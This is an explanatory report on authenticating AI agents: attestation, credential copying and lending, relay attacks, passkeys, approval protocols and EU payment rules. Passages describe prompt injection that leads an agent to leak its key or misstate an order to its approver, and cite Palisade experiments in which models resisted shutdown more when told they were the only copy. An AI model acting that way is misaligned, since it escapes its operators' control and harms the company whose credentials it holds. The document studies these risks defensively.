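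Much of the dispute is about the term "multi-factor authentication", which Davé reserves for steps that a person performs and Hurst applies to combinations of evidence about a machine. Davé's first recommendation is attestation, and both writers suggest SPIFFE as a way to implement it. Both also want short-lived credentials instead of stored secrets. A company could follow either one's advice and end up with nearly the same system.

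Hurst and Davé differ on whether attestation counts as several factors, and Davé's position is stronger. An attestation report contains measurements of what the software is, signed with a key that the chip has, so it covers two categories in Hurst's scheme. But the measurements are only as reliable as that key, because anyone who extracts it, as Chuang and colleagues did, can sign any measurements they like. A security key that Ana unlocks with her fingerprint is also a single object, but a thief who steals it still needs her fingerprint to use it.

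Davé's alternatives don't supply a second proof of identity either. A policy about which workloads may communicate is authorization, and having the latest security patches doesn't identify a machine, because thousands of machines have them.

Hurst's categories also make it easy to count two factors where an attacker faces only one obstacle. They class a login token as something the workload has and an API key as something it knows, but a thief can copy a bearer login token as easily as an API key. A service that required both could count as using two factors, even if the sub-agent kept them in the same file.

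### Behavior, location and vouching

If the three usual factors tend to fail together, a fourth might fail separately. ISO/IEC recognizes behavior as a separate factor, based on what someone or something "typically does". Its definition of inherence excludes agents because it is limited to physical existence, but its definition of behavior doesn't mention a body.

Checking behavior offers some protection against stolen keys, because a thief who copies the sub-agent's keys to a laptop and uses different software will probably behave differently. An attacker who compromises the sub-agent itself gets its habits along with its keys, although unusual orders may still reveal the attack. If Ana's company has always bought about 400 seals, an order for 4,000 looks odd no matter which software sent it. Noticing this is useful to the supplier, but it doesn't establish who sent the order.

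The agreed text of a new Payment Services Regulation (Council of the EU, 2026) makes a similar distinction. It counts behavior as inherence only when the body produces it, which would presumably include the rhythm of someone's typing. It lets payment companies use data such as a payer's transaction history and usual behavior to monitor transactions for fraud.

The same list of monitoring data includes the range of network addresses from which someone opened the account. For the sub-agent, a location check works best as a restriction on a key. If the supplier accepts the key only from the company's addresses, a thief can't use a copy from any other address. In the Drift case, a customer that accepted tokens only from Drift's addresses could have rejected copies sent from elsewhere. But the restriction doesn't stop an attacker who runs a program on the sub-agent's server, because every program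 on the company's network has an acceptable address. An agent in the cloud may also get a new address whenever it restarts.

Brainard, Juels and colleagues proposed a different fourth factor in *Fourth-Factor Authentication: Somebody You Know* (2006). An employee who has lost a hardware token asks a colleague to vouch for them, and the colleague uses their own token to help the employee get temporary access. This is similar to recognition by a guard, which the National Bureau of Standards listed under "something the person is" in 1975, but any colleague can do it and the computer system has a procedure for it.

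Agents could vouch for one another in a similar way. When the orchestrating agent starts the sub-agent, the orchestrator's software could sign a statement that this new process, with this public key, belongs to Ana's order. If the orchestrating agent runs on a different server, a thief who controls only the sub-agent's server can't forge such a statement for another process.

A colleague who vouches for someone recognizes their face or voice at that moment, but an orchestrating agent can confirm only that it started a process. Someone else may have taken control of that process since. Vouching again every hour would add nothing unless the agent also checked something new. Anyone who takes over the orchestrating agent can also vouch for any number of impostors.

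### Two elements from one category

For people, using different categories is a convenient way to get independence, because thieves commonly steal each in a different way, such as collecting passwords through a fake website or taking a phone from a pocket. But categories are only a rough guide, and it is reasonable to ask whether two independent proofs from the same category should count as two factors.

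*Independence of the elements for SCA*, from the European Banking Authority (EBA), contains this question, which someone submitted to the EBA. Strong customer authentication (SCA) is the law's term for using two or more elements. In a 2018 opinion on the current rules, the EBA had said that the elements must belong to two different categories.

The new regulation keeps this requirement with one exception. Under Article 85(12) of the Council of the EU text, a payment company may use two inherence elements if it can show its national authority that they remain fully independent at all times and that the procedure is highly secure. Within 18 months of the regulation's entry into force, the EBA must write guidelines on how to assess their independence. The law firm A&L Goodbody's guide *PSD3 and PSR* (2026) gives two biometric factors as an example. Two passwords or two security keys don't qualify,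 even if the keys are stored in different places.

The reason for favoring inherence was partly commercial. The Council of the EU's *Presidency Discussion Note* (2025) reports that some governments expected the exception to boost innovation, while others asked what independence between elements meant. The note proposed explaining that independence depends on measures covering "technology, algorithms and parameters", which follows the wording of the current technical rules.

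The regulation is not yet law. The Council adopted its position on October 29, 2026, by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A committee of the European Parliament approved the text on December 1, and the final vote is scheduled for December 14 (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). Most of the rules would apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force.

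An agent can't benefit from the exception, because the text defines inherence through the body. Suppose the rule applied to the sub-agent, and its order needed signatures from two keys, kept in hardware on separate machines with different administrators, and each machine checked the order before signing. Few single failures would defeat both keys, but both are possessions, so they would fail the category requirement. An API key and a signing key on one server might count as knowledge and possession, and would then fail only the independence requirement. A regulator who checked the categories but assumed independence would accept this weaker pair.

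EU law exempts some automated company payments from strong customer authentication. A&L Goodbody lists secure corporate payment processes among the current exemptions. The EBA has to draw up new exemptions under the regulation, and one criterion it may use is whether the payer is a consumer. Ana's company may therefore be able to automate some payments without anyone deciding what counts as a machine's second factor.

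### Assurance levels for agents

NIST's three assurance levels let services state briefly how strong a login must be. Nothing comparable exists for agents, so the supplier can't just demand a certain level for orders over $5,000. When NIST asked about strong authentication for agents, SpruceID recommended "borrowing heavily" from these levels and developing a method for agents that maps to them. The method would require cryptographic authentication using modules validated under a US government standard, central key management by the organization that owns the agent, and clear accountability to people where a situation calls for it.

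SpruceID did not define any levels. Most of NIST's conditions for AAL3, the highest level, have a plausible counterpart for the sub-agent:

| AAL3 condition for Ana | Possible counterpart for the sub-agent |
|---|---|
| Phishing resistance | A signature that covers the supplier's address or the particular connection |
| Replay resistance | A fresh random number in each proof |
| Key can't leave its device | A key in a hardware module |
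| New login after 12 hours at most | A token that expires when the task ends |
| Two different factors | Two proofs that a takeover of one server can't expose |
| Authentication intent | Approval by Ana, since the sub-agent has nobody to press a button |

The first four are mostly engineering problems, and companies can already buy or build what they need. Requiring Ana's approval for every order would defeat much of the purpose of having an agent, so a sensible scheme would probably reserve it for the highest level.

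The two-factor requirement needs the most rethinking, and another of SpruceID's recommendations would make it harder to meet. SpruceID suggests giving identity and authentication factors to an agent's runtime environment as a resource, like storage or network access. This is practical and close to what SPIRE does, but anything that takes over the environment gets all the factors in it. A level that required independence would therefore need at least one proof from outside the environment.

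The supplier would also have trouble checking an agent's level. Two valid signatures look the same whether the keys are stored on separate guarded machines or in one folder on a laptop. Attestation can show that a particular key is in protected hardware, but not that a different administrator controls the other machine. For that, the supplier would have to rely on an auditor or a contract with Ana's company.

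## Copied, lent and shared credentials

Storing keys in separate places helps little if Ana's company or its agent lets someone else use them. NIST's assurance levels protect against theft but not deliberate sharing. Temoshok and colleagues hold subscribers responsible for keeping their secrets private, and add that in most cases "very few technical controls" can detect and prevent such sharing.

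It isn't clear when an agent has given away a credential willfully. If an email from a stranger persuaded the sub-agent to send out its key, Ana's company would call this theft, because nobody there agreed to it. The supplier could reply that the holder of the key gave it away. Either way, the supplier would then receive valid signatures from a stranger.

### Why people rarely share everything

Ana might tell a colleague her password before going on vacation. She is much less likely to lend her password, security key and phone together, because she would have to arrange the handover, do without the key and phone, and answer for whatever the colleague did with them. She can't lend her fingerprint. Logins to her account from Lisbon and Chicago within the same hour also look suspicious, because she couldn't have traveled between them that quickly.

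An agent has almost none of these restraints. It can share a key and still have it. Simultaneous logins from different data centers may be normal. Nobody can fire or sue the sub-agent because, as Otsuka and colleagues note, agents have no legal personhood. Ana's company, which has a contract with the supplier, is still liable. That gives the people who configure the agent a reason to be careful, but it doesn't directly affect what the agent puts in a message, and Moltbook's agents put credentials in theirs.

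Companies also share keys among their own agents because it saves work. The 45.6 percent in the survey Otsuka and colleagues cite is a share of organizations, so it doesn't measure how many agents use shared keys or how many use each key. They also cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in companies, which found 144 for every human identity. At that ratio, a company with 200 human accounts would have 28,800 non-human ones to keep track of.

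### Four cases

Suppose the supplier has recorded the public key of Ana's sub-agent. Someone other than the original sub-agent could come to use the matching private key in several ways, and restoring the sub-agent from a backup raises a similar problem:

| What happens | What the supplier sees | Is it the same agent? |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the key into other software | Valid signatures, perhaps from a new address | No |
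| Someone copies the whole agent, with its key and memory | Valid signatures and familiar behavior from both copies | Both have an equal claim at first |
| The sub-agent keeps its key but signs requests for another agent | Valid signatures from the usual place | The signer is the same, but another agent chose the order |
| The company restores the sub-agent from an old snapshot | Valid signatures, perhaps on an order it has already received | Yes, by most accounts, but with some memory missing |

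An administrator may copy a whole agent for legitimate reasons, such as duplicating the sub-agent's virtual machine to get through a busy week. Each copy then has a note in memory that $6,000 remains to be spent, so together they can spend $12,000 without either exceeding its limit. Only a party that receives orders from both copies, such as the supplier or a budget server at Ana's company, can add them up.

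Lending hides the borrowing agent from the supplier, unlike delegation, in which an agent acts under its own name with authority that the supplier can check. The borrower might belong to a company that the supplier has banned, or to one that wants the discount Ana's company negotiated. The supplier records the order as coming from Ana's company, which may have to pay for it.

Restoring a snapshot can cause trouble even without an attacker. Suppose the company saves the sub-agent's state at 1 p.m., the sub-agent orders 400 seals at 1:30, and its server fails at 2. The restored sub-agent has no record of the order and places it again. The supplier receives two properly signed orders with different times. It could recognize the repeat if the orchestrating agent had given the job an order number before the snapshot. Restoring a machine can also return its random number generator to an earlier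 state. In some common signature schemes, signing two different messages with the same random number lets anyone who has both signatures calculate the private key.

### Counting agents

Whether two copies are one agent also matters in law. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) distinguish two kinds of identification in *How to Count AIs*. "Thin" identification connects each action by an AI system to a human principal. "Thick" identification sorts AI systems into lasting units, each with a coherent set of goals, so that the law can penalize the one that did the harm.

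They explain why goals matter with a pair of identical twins. If the twins are indifferent to each other, punishing the wrong one deters nobody. If both are happy as long as either gets what she wants, the law has to treat them as a single agent and punish both. (Arbel and colleagues also cite a Brazilian court that ordered two twins to pay child support because a DNA test could not show which was the father.)

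By this standard, the two copies made for the busy week are one agent, since they pursue the same purchases for the same company. If someone steals one copy and tells it to buy for another firm, there are two agents, even though nearly all their files are identical. The restored sub-agent is still the old one because its goals haven't changed. These answers are sensible, but the supplier cannot observe goals, and Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that two instances may behave alike while pursuing different ones. They also ask how much of an agent an owner can replace before it becomes a new one, and what to do with copies that have the original's weights but not its conversation.

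In shutdown experiments by Palisade Research, models that already resisted being shut down resisted more when the researchers wrote in the prompt that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues read this as a sign that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. This evidence is weak, because rewording a prompt can change a model's behavior for many other reasons.

One proposed solution is a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp". AI systems would run it, identifiable people would own it, and it could hold property and be sued. An action would count as the corporation's only if it came with the corporation's digital certificate. A supplier that received an order for shaft seals would then know who owed the money, whichever copy of the AI had placed the order, and would need to know little else.

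Thick identity is supposed to emerge from incentives. The AI systems in charge would guard the certificate because they could lose money and computing power they need for their goals if it were misused, and badly run corporations would go bankrupt. Nobody has tried this. An AI system could copy or lend the certificate like any other key, and bankruptcy would eliminate careless corporations only after they had caused losses.

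### Credentials that are costly to share

Cryptographers working on anonymous credentials have also tried to discourage sharing by giving the holder something to lose. These credentials let a person prove, for example, that she has a subscription without revealing who she is. Because the service can't tell its subscribers apart, it can't detect twenty people using one subscription.

One way to deter sharing is to link the credential to a valuable secret outside the system, such as the key to the user's bank account, so that sharing the credential also shares the account. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya objected in 2001 that such a key doesn't always exist. Their paper, *An Efficient System for Non-transferable Anonymous Credentials with Optional Anonymity Revocation*, proposed all-or-nothing sharing, in which lending one credential gives the borrower all of the user's other credentials in the system.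 Their method encrypts each of the user's secret keys with another of her keys, in a circle, so a borrower who has one key can decrypt the next, and so on until they have them all.

This would work badly for the sub-agent. If it has only one credential, sharing it puts no others at risk. If it has many, the circle undoes the usual precaution of giving an agent separate keys with narrow permissions. A tool that printed the supplier key to a log would also expose the stock database key, because an accidental leak has the same effect as deliberate sharing.

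The deterrent also works only if the holder would mind the loss. In an earlier design for pseudonym systems, Lysyanskaya and colleagues have an authority register each user's true identity, and they describe invalid users as those "who have nothing to lose in the outside world." The sub-agent has nothing to lose, but Ana's company does. The supplier could require a $10,000 deposit that anyone with the sub-agent's key could withdraw, which would give the company a strong reason to store the key carefully and not lend it. But an attacker who stole the key would also get the deposit.

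### Relays and distance

A borrower doesn't need the key if the key's holder will answer challenges, and the holder may not realize it is helping. *Security of Distance-Bounding*, by Avoine, Bingöl and colleagues, traces this kind of attack to a chess puzzle that Conway described in 1976. A novice plays two grandmasters by mail and forwards each one's moves to the other, which guarantees the novice a win in one game or a draw in both.

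Researchers have done the same with bank cards. A customer puts a card into a rigged terminal to pay for something cheap, while an attacker elsewhere puts a fake card into a real terminal to buy something expensive. The attackers' equipment forwards every message between the real terminal and the real card. The customer enters the PIN, and the expensive purchase goes through despite strong cryptography and two factors. Cryptographers call this mafia fraud. Avoine and colleagues explain that ordinary cryptography can't stop it because every message is genuine.

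Distance bounding uses the speed of light to detect the relay. The verifier sends a challenge, measures the time *t* until the response arrives, subtracts the time *p* that the device needs to compute it, and calculates

distance = *c* × (*t* − *p*) / 2

where *c* is the speed of light. A relay adds delay, so the card appears to be too far away. The calculation requires *p* to be tiny and predictable, which rules out ordinary signatures. If a device takes 100 milliseconds to sign and this varies by 0.1 percent, the uncertainty is 0.1 milliseconds. Light travels 30 km in that time, so the estimate could be off by 15 km. (Avoine and colleagues give 30,000 km, apparently a slip for 30,000 meters.)

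*On the Root of Trust Identification Problem* (2020) makes the same objection for security chips in computers, where signing times vary far more than the few nanoseconds these protocols tolerate. It also points out that knowing a device is nearby doesn't identify it if other devices are in range. A data center may contain thousands. The supplier also can't expect the sub-agent to be at any particular distance, since it can legitimately run on another continent.

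A simple relay is less useful against an online order than at a shop counter. If the sub-agent uses mutual TLS, which ties its signature to one encrypted connection, an attacker who forwards the traffic can't read or change it, so the supplier receives the order that the sub-agent meant to send.

Mutual TLS doesn't stop a sub-agent from lending its credential. The borrowing agent can open its own connection to the supplier and ask the sub-agent to sign a hash of the handshake messages. The supplier accepts the signature, and the borrower controls the connection. Cryptographers call this terrorist fraud. *Security Framework for Quantum Distance-Bounding* (2026) places it between mafia fraud and handing over the key, because the help works for the current session but doesn't let the borrower authenticate alone later. This benefits the lender, which can stop signing at any time but couldn't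 take back a copied key.

Relays are a more serious problem for attestation, where the supplier wants evidence about a particular machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes an attacker who obtains a genuine attestation report from their own server and presents it alongside a reputable organization's published certificates. A verifier accepts the combination if it doesn't check whether both belong to the same machine.

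*PRA-TLS* (2026) proposes a check against borrowed reports. Protected environments on the same machine can derive a secret key that environments on other machines can't. One of them encrypts the verifier's random number with this key, and the application that contacted the verifier has to decrypt it. If an attacker has forwarded the request to another machine, decryption fails. But an approved sub-agent that signs orders for strangers would pass, because its report comes from its own machine.

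### Proving unrestricted control of a key

Lending a key used to require some trust, because the borrower could keep a key they were given, and a lender who held on to it could refuse to sign. Protected hardware removes much of that risk. *Complete Knowledge*, by Kelkar, Babel and colleagues, describes how a key's owner can "encumber" it by having the hardware generate the key and allow only certain uses.

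The main example is vote selling. A voter keeps her voting key in hardware that will sign a ballot for only one candidate, so she can sell a briber an enforceable promise that any vote she casts will go to that candidate. She can still use the key for other purposes, such as moving her cryptocurrency, so she gives up very little. If the election system asks her to prove that she knows the key, she and the hardware can produce a valid proof together, although she has never seen the key and can't use it freely.

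*Liquefaction* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) presents a wallet platform on which people can rent out, share or pool keys under rules that the hardware enforces. Much of the cryptocurrency world assumes that each key has one owner. The platform breaks that assumption even for soulbound tokens, which are supposed to stay with one owner permanently.

Ana's company could rent out the sub-agent's key in the same way. The hardware might sign another firm's orders, but only for gaskets and up to $500 a day. All-or-nothing sharing wouldn't discourage this, because the other firm never receives a key that would decrypt the rest.

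Kelkar and colleagues respond with a proof of complete knowledge, which shows that the prover can use the key for anything. One version relies on the chips that people use to mine Bitcoin:

1. The verifier sets a puzzle that requires an enormous number of hash computations involving the key, with a time limit.
2. The prover needs a mining chip to finish in time.
3. The chip accepts only unencrypted input, so the prover can read whatever goes into it.
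4. Solving the puzzle exposes enough of this input for the prover to recover the whole key with high probability.

The prover therefore has the key, or could easily have taken it, so a briber can no longer rely on restrictions. Another version uses protected hardware running a program that reveals the key to its owner on request. That version fails if someone can forge attestation reports.

Few companies have mining chips. *SPoCK* (D'Antona, Hoffmann and Pietrzak, 2026) could let honest users produce the proof on standard computers, because it makes the prover compute the hashes one after another, so far fewer are needed. This is especially hard for several parties who each hold part of a key, because every step requires another round of messages between them. A variant that needs a lot of memory offers better protection against keys restricted by protected hardware.

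For agents, proofs of complete knowledge conflict with the usual advice about storing keys. Such a proof shows that somebody can read the key, while NIST's highest assurance level requires a key that can't leave its hardware. A thief can copy the sub-agent's key if it is readable. If the hardware keeps the key unreadable, the supplier can't tell what rules the hardware applies to it, or who else benefits from those rules, unless the hardware also attests to the program that controls the key. A proof of complete knowledge also doesn't show that only one party has the key, since a prover who can read it can give it to others.

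Kelkar and colleagues found a more promising use in "key-coupling", a proof that one party knows two keys. Two owners can pass an ordinary proof together without revealing their keys to each other, but to pass a proof of complete knowledge, at least one of them would have to let the other learn their key. The supplier could use this to test a claim that two purchasing agents belong to the same company. However, a company that correctly gives each agent its own unreadable key would fail the test.

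### An agent with sealed passwords

Restricting a key can also have an honest purpose. In 2024, developers from Nous Research and Teleport/Flashbots used protected hardware to show that no person could post from an AI agent's account on X, then still widely known as Twitter. As Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* explains, people who know an account's password can't prove that they have forgotten it. The developers therefore arranged never to learn it:

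1. They gave the program in the protected environment the password to an existing email account. The program checked that the account had no recovery options, then changed the password to one it generated itself.
2. It logged in to the X account and changed that password too. It linked the account to the sealed email address, removed any phone number and connected apps, and ended all other sessions.
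3. It obtained an OAuth token so that the agent, called TEE_HEE, could post without using a browser.
4. The hardware signed a report containing the account's name and a hash of the software.

The program requested the report immediately after resetting the password. Because the developers published the code, anyone could check that the program would produce such a report only after taking over the account. The agent then posted every 30 minutes.

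The experiment demonstrates exclusive control of a password well, and it dealt with easily overlooked ways into the account, such as resetting the password by email. It is less convincing as proof that the agent was autonomous. The model ran elsewhere, through a service called OpenRouter, which Nous Research relied on to run the requested model faithfully. The developers could also switch off the machine. After seven days, the program was to print the passwords to a log so that an administrator could recover the account. From then on, the original report's signature would still be valid, but the report would no longer show that people were locked out.

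Ana's company could use the same method to assure the supplier that no employee can place orders with the sub-agent's password. But the supplier would have to read the sealed program to know whether the program also accepts orders from other firms.

### Limiting the damage

Since a supplier can't reliably prevent copying or lending, it has to limit what they cost. Four common measures have different effects in each case:

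| | Key copied | Whole agent copied | Key lent | Snapshot restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate key for each instance | The thief gets one instance's permissions | Helps if the copy has to get a new key | No effect | Helps if the restored agent has to get a new key |
| Short lifetime | The thief's access soon ends | Ends the copy's access if it can't renew | No effect while the lender can renew | An old key has probably expired |
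| Counter | Exposes the copy once both are in use | Same | No effect | May cause a false alarm |
| Revocation | Ends the thief's access | Ends access for every copy with that key | Ends the loan and the lender's own access | Still applies if the supplier keeps the list |

Giving each agent its own key limits the damage from a leak but doesn't make a leak less likely. Suppose Ana's company runs 50 sub-agents and each has a 0.2 percent chance per month of leaking its key. The monthly chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.998^50, or about 9.5 percent, whether or not they share a key. With a shared key, the thief can act as all 50, and the supplier can't tell from its records which one leaked it. Canceling the key also stops all 50, so the company may hesitate to do it. With separate keys, the company can cancel the leaked one and leave the other 49 agents working.

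**Short lifetimes** limit how long a stolen key can be used, even if nobody notices the theft. A thief who copies a one-hour key at a random moment can use it for 30 minutes on average, provided the issuer checks the process again before renewing the key.

**Counters** can reveal that a copy exists. Many web security keys include a number in each signature and increase it every time, and an agent's software could do the same. If the supplier last received number 412 from the sub-agent, a thief who has copied its key and counter can send an order with number 413, and the supplier will accept it. When the real sub-agent sends its own 413, the supplier knows that something is wrong, but not which sender is genuine. OAuth services get a similar warning by replacing a refresh token after each use. If an old token comes back, the service can cancel the current one, which locks out both the thief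 and the owner.

A counter fails if the real sub-agent finishes its job and never returns, or if the thief uses the key only at a supplier that the sub-agent doesn't visit. It can also raise a false alarm when the company restores the sub-agent from a snapshot. If the snapshot contains number 405, the restored sub-agent's next order looks like one from a clone. The company can avoid this by keeping the counter in hardware that a restore doesn't affect, or by giving the restored sub-agent a new key.

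Camenisch and Lysyanskaya's one-time credentials have a much harsher form of clone detection. If they are combined with all-or-nothing sharing, showing one twice lets the verifier use all of the holder's credentials. This might deter a person from cheating, but one careless restore of an agent could give the supplier every credential the agent has.

**Revocation** works only if someone notices the problem and the supplier learns of it. If the supplier downloads a list of canceled keys every 15 minutes, a thief may be able to keep using a canceled key for up to 15 minutes. Many access tokens contain everything a service needs to check them, so the service doesn't contact the issuer and may accept a canceled token until it expires.

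Revocation is the only one of the four that can stop a willing lender, but the supplier first has to discover the loan. The supplier can't detect it from the signatures, though it might notice unusual orders, such as a pump manufacturer suddenly buying dental equipment.

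## The human operator: proving that a person is present and consents

People also lend their own logins to agents, often without thinking of it as lending. Suppose Ana has an assistant on her laptop that can control her browser and read her messages, and she asks it to reorder gaskets from a website where she has an account. The website has no login for agents, so the assistant uses hers.

How much the assistant can do alone depends on how Ana logs in. One option is a passkey, a key pair that her laptop or phone creates for a single website and uses instead of a password.

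| How Ana logs in | What the assistant can do | What it still needs from her |
|---|---|---|
| Password | Type it, or let the browser fill it in | Nothing, once it has access |
| Code sent by email or text message | Read it, if her messages also arrive on the laptop | Nothing |
| Code from an app on her phone | Type it in | She has to read it out |
| Session that is already open | Use it without logging in | Nothing until the session ends |
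| Passkey unlocked with a fingerprint | Start the login | Her finger |
| Security key | Start the login | Her touch |

A password and a texted code formally count as two factors, but the assistant can supply both because they are available on the laptop. Temoshok and colleagues already restrict codes sent over the telephone network. A service may use them only if it has assessed the risks and offers an alternative.

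Often the assistant doesn't have to log in. NIST recommends ending an AAL2 session after an hour without activity from the subscriber, but the website can't distinguish the assistant's clicks from Ana's, so an assistant that keeps working also keeps the session open. If the hour runs out, the website may accept a password alone to resume the session. It doesn't have to require the second factor again until the session reaches the overall limit of 24 hours.

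*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, separates two checks that a service should make when an agent acts for a user. The service should authenticate the agent's software, and it should authenticate the user and record that she meant to delegate. When an assistant clicks through a website in Ana's open session, the website has authenticated only Ana, before the assistant started, and has no record that she meant to delegate.

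### A passkey login

NIST's defense against software that uses a person's authenticator without her knowledge is authentication intent, which requires the claimant to respond explicitly to each request. Temoshok and colleagues say that the authenticator itself must establish intent, for example with a button. A face scan may not be enough, because a phone's front camera can capture its owner's face while she is doing something else. The phone must therefore also require a tap. They also accept typing in a one-time code, but this makes less sense now that software can copy a code from one screen to another.

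Passkeys follow a web standard called WebAuthn. If Ana's passkey is on her phone or security key, a login goes like this:

1. The website sends a fresh random challenge and its domain name, and specifies whether it requires user verification.
2. The browser checks that the domain name matches the site Ana is visiting and passes the request to her device. A fake site at another address gets no further, because the device has no passkey for that address.
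3. The device waits for Ana to touch or tap it. This tests user presence, meaning that somebody is there.
4. If the website asked for user verification, the device also checks a fingerprint, a face or a PIN. This tests whether the person is someone who enrolled on the device. The fingerprint or PIN never goes to the website.
5. The device signs the challenge and the domain name, together with one bit for user presence and another for user verification.
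6. The website checks the signature, the challenge, the domain name and the two bits.

A colleague who borrows Ana's security key can pass the presence test but needs her PIN or fingerprint to pass verification.

### What software can do without her

If the passkey is stored in ordinary software, a program on Ana's laptop can perform her entire side of the login (steps 2 to 5). It can set both bits without checking anything. Browsers include a virtual authenticator that does this so developers can test login pages. A password manager that stores passkeys normally asks for a PIN or fingerprint, but an agent that controls the screen and knows the PIN may be able to enter it.

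Identifying the kind of authenticator that set the bits requires attestation, which here means a signed statement about the authenticator's maker and security features. Temoshok and colleagues recommend that federal enterprise systems check attestation, but they leave it optional for other systems. Without attestation, a signed challenge shows only that whatever signed it had the right key.

A separate device helps because no program on the laptop can press a button on Ana's keyring. But most security keys have no screen, so Ana can't see which login she is approving. If malware on the laptop starts a login to her bank just when she expects one to the ordering system, her touch approves the bank login. One touch also opens a session in which the assistant can place fifty orders. A phone can show the request on its own screen, so to disguise it an attacker would also have to control the phone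 or whatever tells the phone what to display.

### The case against lending logins to agents

In *Back to the Future* (August 2026), NIST argued that people shouldn't give agents their credentials at all, mainly because doing so weakens accountability. If the assistant orders 4,000 gaskets with Ana's login, the website's records name Ana, and she has no good way to show that she didn't place the order herself. The records no longer provide non-repudiation, the assurance that whoever took an action can't credibly deny it later. NIST considers this loss especially serious for financial transactions and health information.

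For similar reasons, NIST objects to running an agent under a person's computer account. The agent then has all of Ana's permissions as well as her identity, and her company has trouble keeping a central register of its agents. People who set up agents this way also tend to leave long-lived credentials in local files. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. If an agent has to run on a laptop, it should run in a sandbox that limits what it can reach.

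A company can follow this advice because it can issue its purchasing agent an identity and make its own systems accept that identity. A consumer who wants an agent to rebook a flight can't make the airline accept the agent's identity, so she may have to choose between sharing her login and rebooking the flight herself. NIST acknowledges that consumer services are the harder case, and that people will keep sharing credentials unless the secure method is also easy.

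Agents can also ask for credentials in the middle of a job. MCP has a feature called elicitation that lets an agent request more information from its user, and NIST warns that an agent could use it to collect passwords. MCP's documentation advises against using elicitation for sensitive information.

### FIDO's work on agents

On April 28, the FIDO Alliance, the industry group that promotes passkeys, announced two efforts on AI agents (FIDO Alliance, 2026). A new working group is developing a safer way for people to let agents log in on their behalf. The second effort covers purchases and starts from Google's and Mastercard's designs for signed payment instructions.

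FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes the goal as letting an agent sign in for a user without holding the user's raw credentials. Users would approve specific actions through phishing-resistant methods, and could review and revoke what they had allowed. The working group also wants clear boundaries between actions users start and actions agents start. The gasket website currently can't tell the two apart.

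FIDO says its technical extensions and best practices are still in development. In August, NIST said FIDO's work on authenticators for agents was in its early phases. A website that wants to admit agents today must therefore rely on OAuth tokens or its own arrangements.

### Approval on a second device

Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), the protocol that GitGuardian recommends for human approvals, comes from the OpenID Foundation. It lets Ana approve on her phone something that software started elsewhere. For the order that came to $6,400, it could work like this:

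1. The orchestrating agent's software authenticates itself to the company's authorization server. It names Ana as the person to ask, specifies the access it wants and supplies a short message for her.
2. The server replies with a request number and an expiry time. The agent can do other work while it waits.
3. The server sends a notification to the phone that Ana registered earlier.
4. Ana reads the request, approves it and authenticates, perhaps with a passkey on the phone.
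5. The agent's software asks the server every few seconds whether Ana has answered. Alternatively, the server notifies the software.
6. If she approved, the server issues an access token and the agent places the order.

Ana doesn't need a browser open, and software on the agent's server can't tap the button on her phone. But the agent's software supplies the message she reads. A hijacked agent could write "400 seals" in that message and then order 4,000. An ordinary token that permits "placing orders" would allow either order.

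The company can prevent this by having the agent submit the order as structured data, with separate fields for the supplier, item, quantity and price. The server then uses the same data for the message on Ana's phone and for the limits in the token. The supplier also has to enforce those limits. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that NIST mentions, supports requests of this kind.

### Do people read what they approve?

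Attackers who have stolen a password sometimes send its owner repeated login notifications until she approves one, a tactic called MFA bombing. NIST warns that an agent that asks for approval too often can have a similar effect without any attacker. Its users get into the habit of clicking "allow" to keep the work moving. South expects users to face thousands of authorization requests as agents spread.

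The most detailed measurements come from programming agents, which ask before they run commands on a developer's computer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's programming agent approve 97 percent of permission prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites an earlier figure of 93 percent. Most of the commands are probably harmless and an attentive user would approve them too, so these rates don't prove that people are careless. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7 percent of software practitioners believed they read permission requests carefully.

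Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous request. It paid 1,053 testers to take part in what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one prompt to a clearly dangerous command that would not run. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a classifier instead of the user judges each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

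The testers caught only six commands that the classifier missed. Requiring both checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent.

Anthropic published these results when it made auto mode the default, and it benefits from a product that interrupts people less. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. The decline over a session may partly reflect the fact that people who click quickly get through more prompts. But even if real developers were three times as careful as the testers, they would miss more than half of the dangerous commands.

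An order for seals may be easier for Ana to judge than a command is for a developer. But if she did no better than the testers, her approval would reduce the risk with two keys on one server only from 0.51 percent to 0.44 percent.

Even a careful reader can't properly assess some approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent proceed without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file.

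One remedy is to ask for approval less often, for a whole plan rather than each action. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the agent's plans, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. They may reject many plans because the work is poor rather than dangerous, but they evidently read them. NIST points to approved "flight plans" as a way to reduce consent fatigue. Ana might approve a plan to buy up to 400 seals from one of three named suppliers for at most $6,500. Software outside the model would have to enforce those limits, because a hostile email could mislead the model after she approved the plan.

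Standing rules also reduce the number of prompts, but people tend to write them too broadly. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that lets commands run without approval. According to Anthropic, some of these rules allow any command, and many others allow any Python program, which is almost as broad in practice.

Fatigue doesn't affect a classifier, but a classifier can't consent for Ana. If it allows the $6,400 order, the company has some evidence that the order was safe but no evidence that Ana agreed to it.

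### Paying while Ana is away

Under EU and UK rules, a payment company must generally apply strong customer authentication, which requires two independent elements, when a user initiates an electronic payment. The law firm Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) explains that this traditionally assumes that a person enters a PIN, provides a biometric or responds to a notification. None of the current rules explicitly covers authentication initiated by something other than a person.

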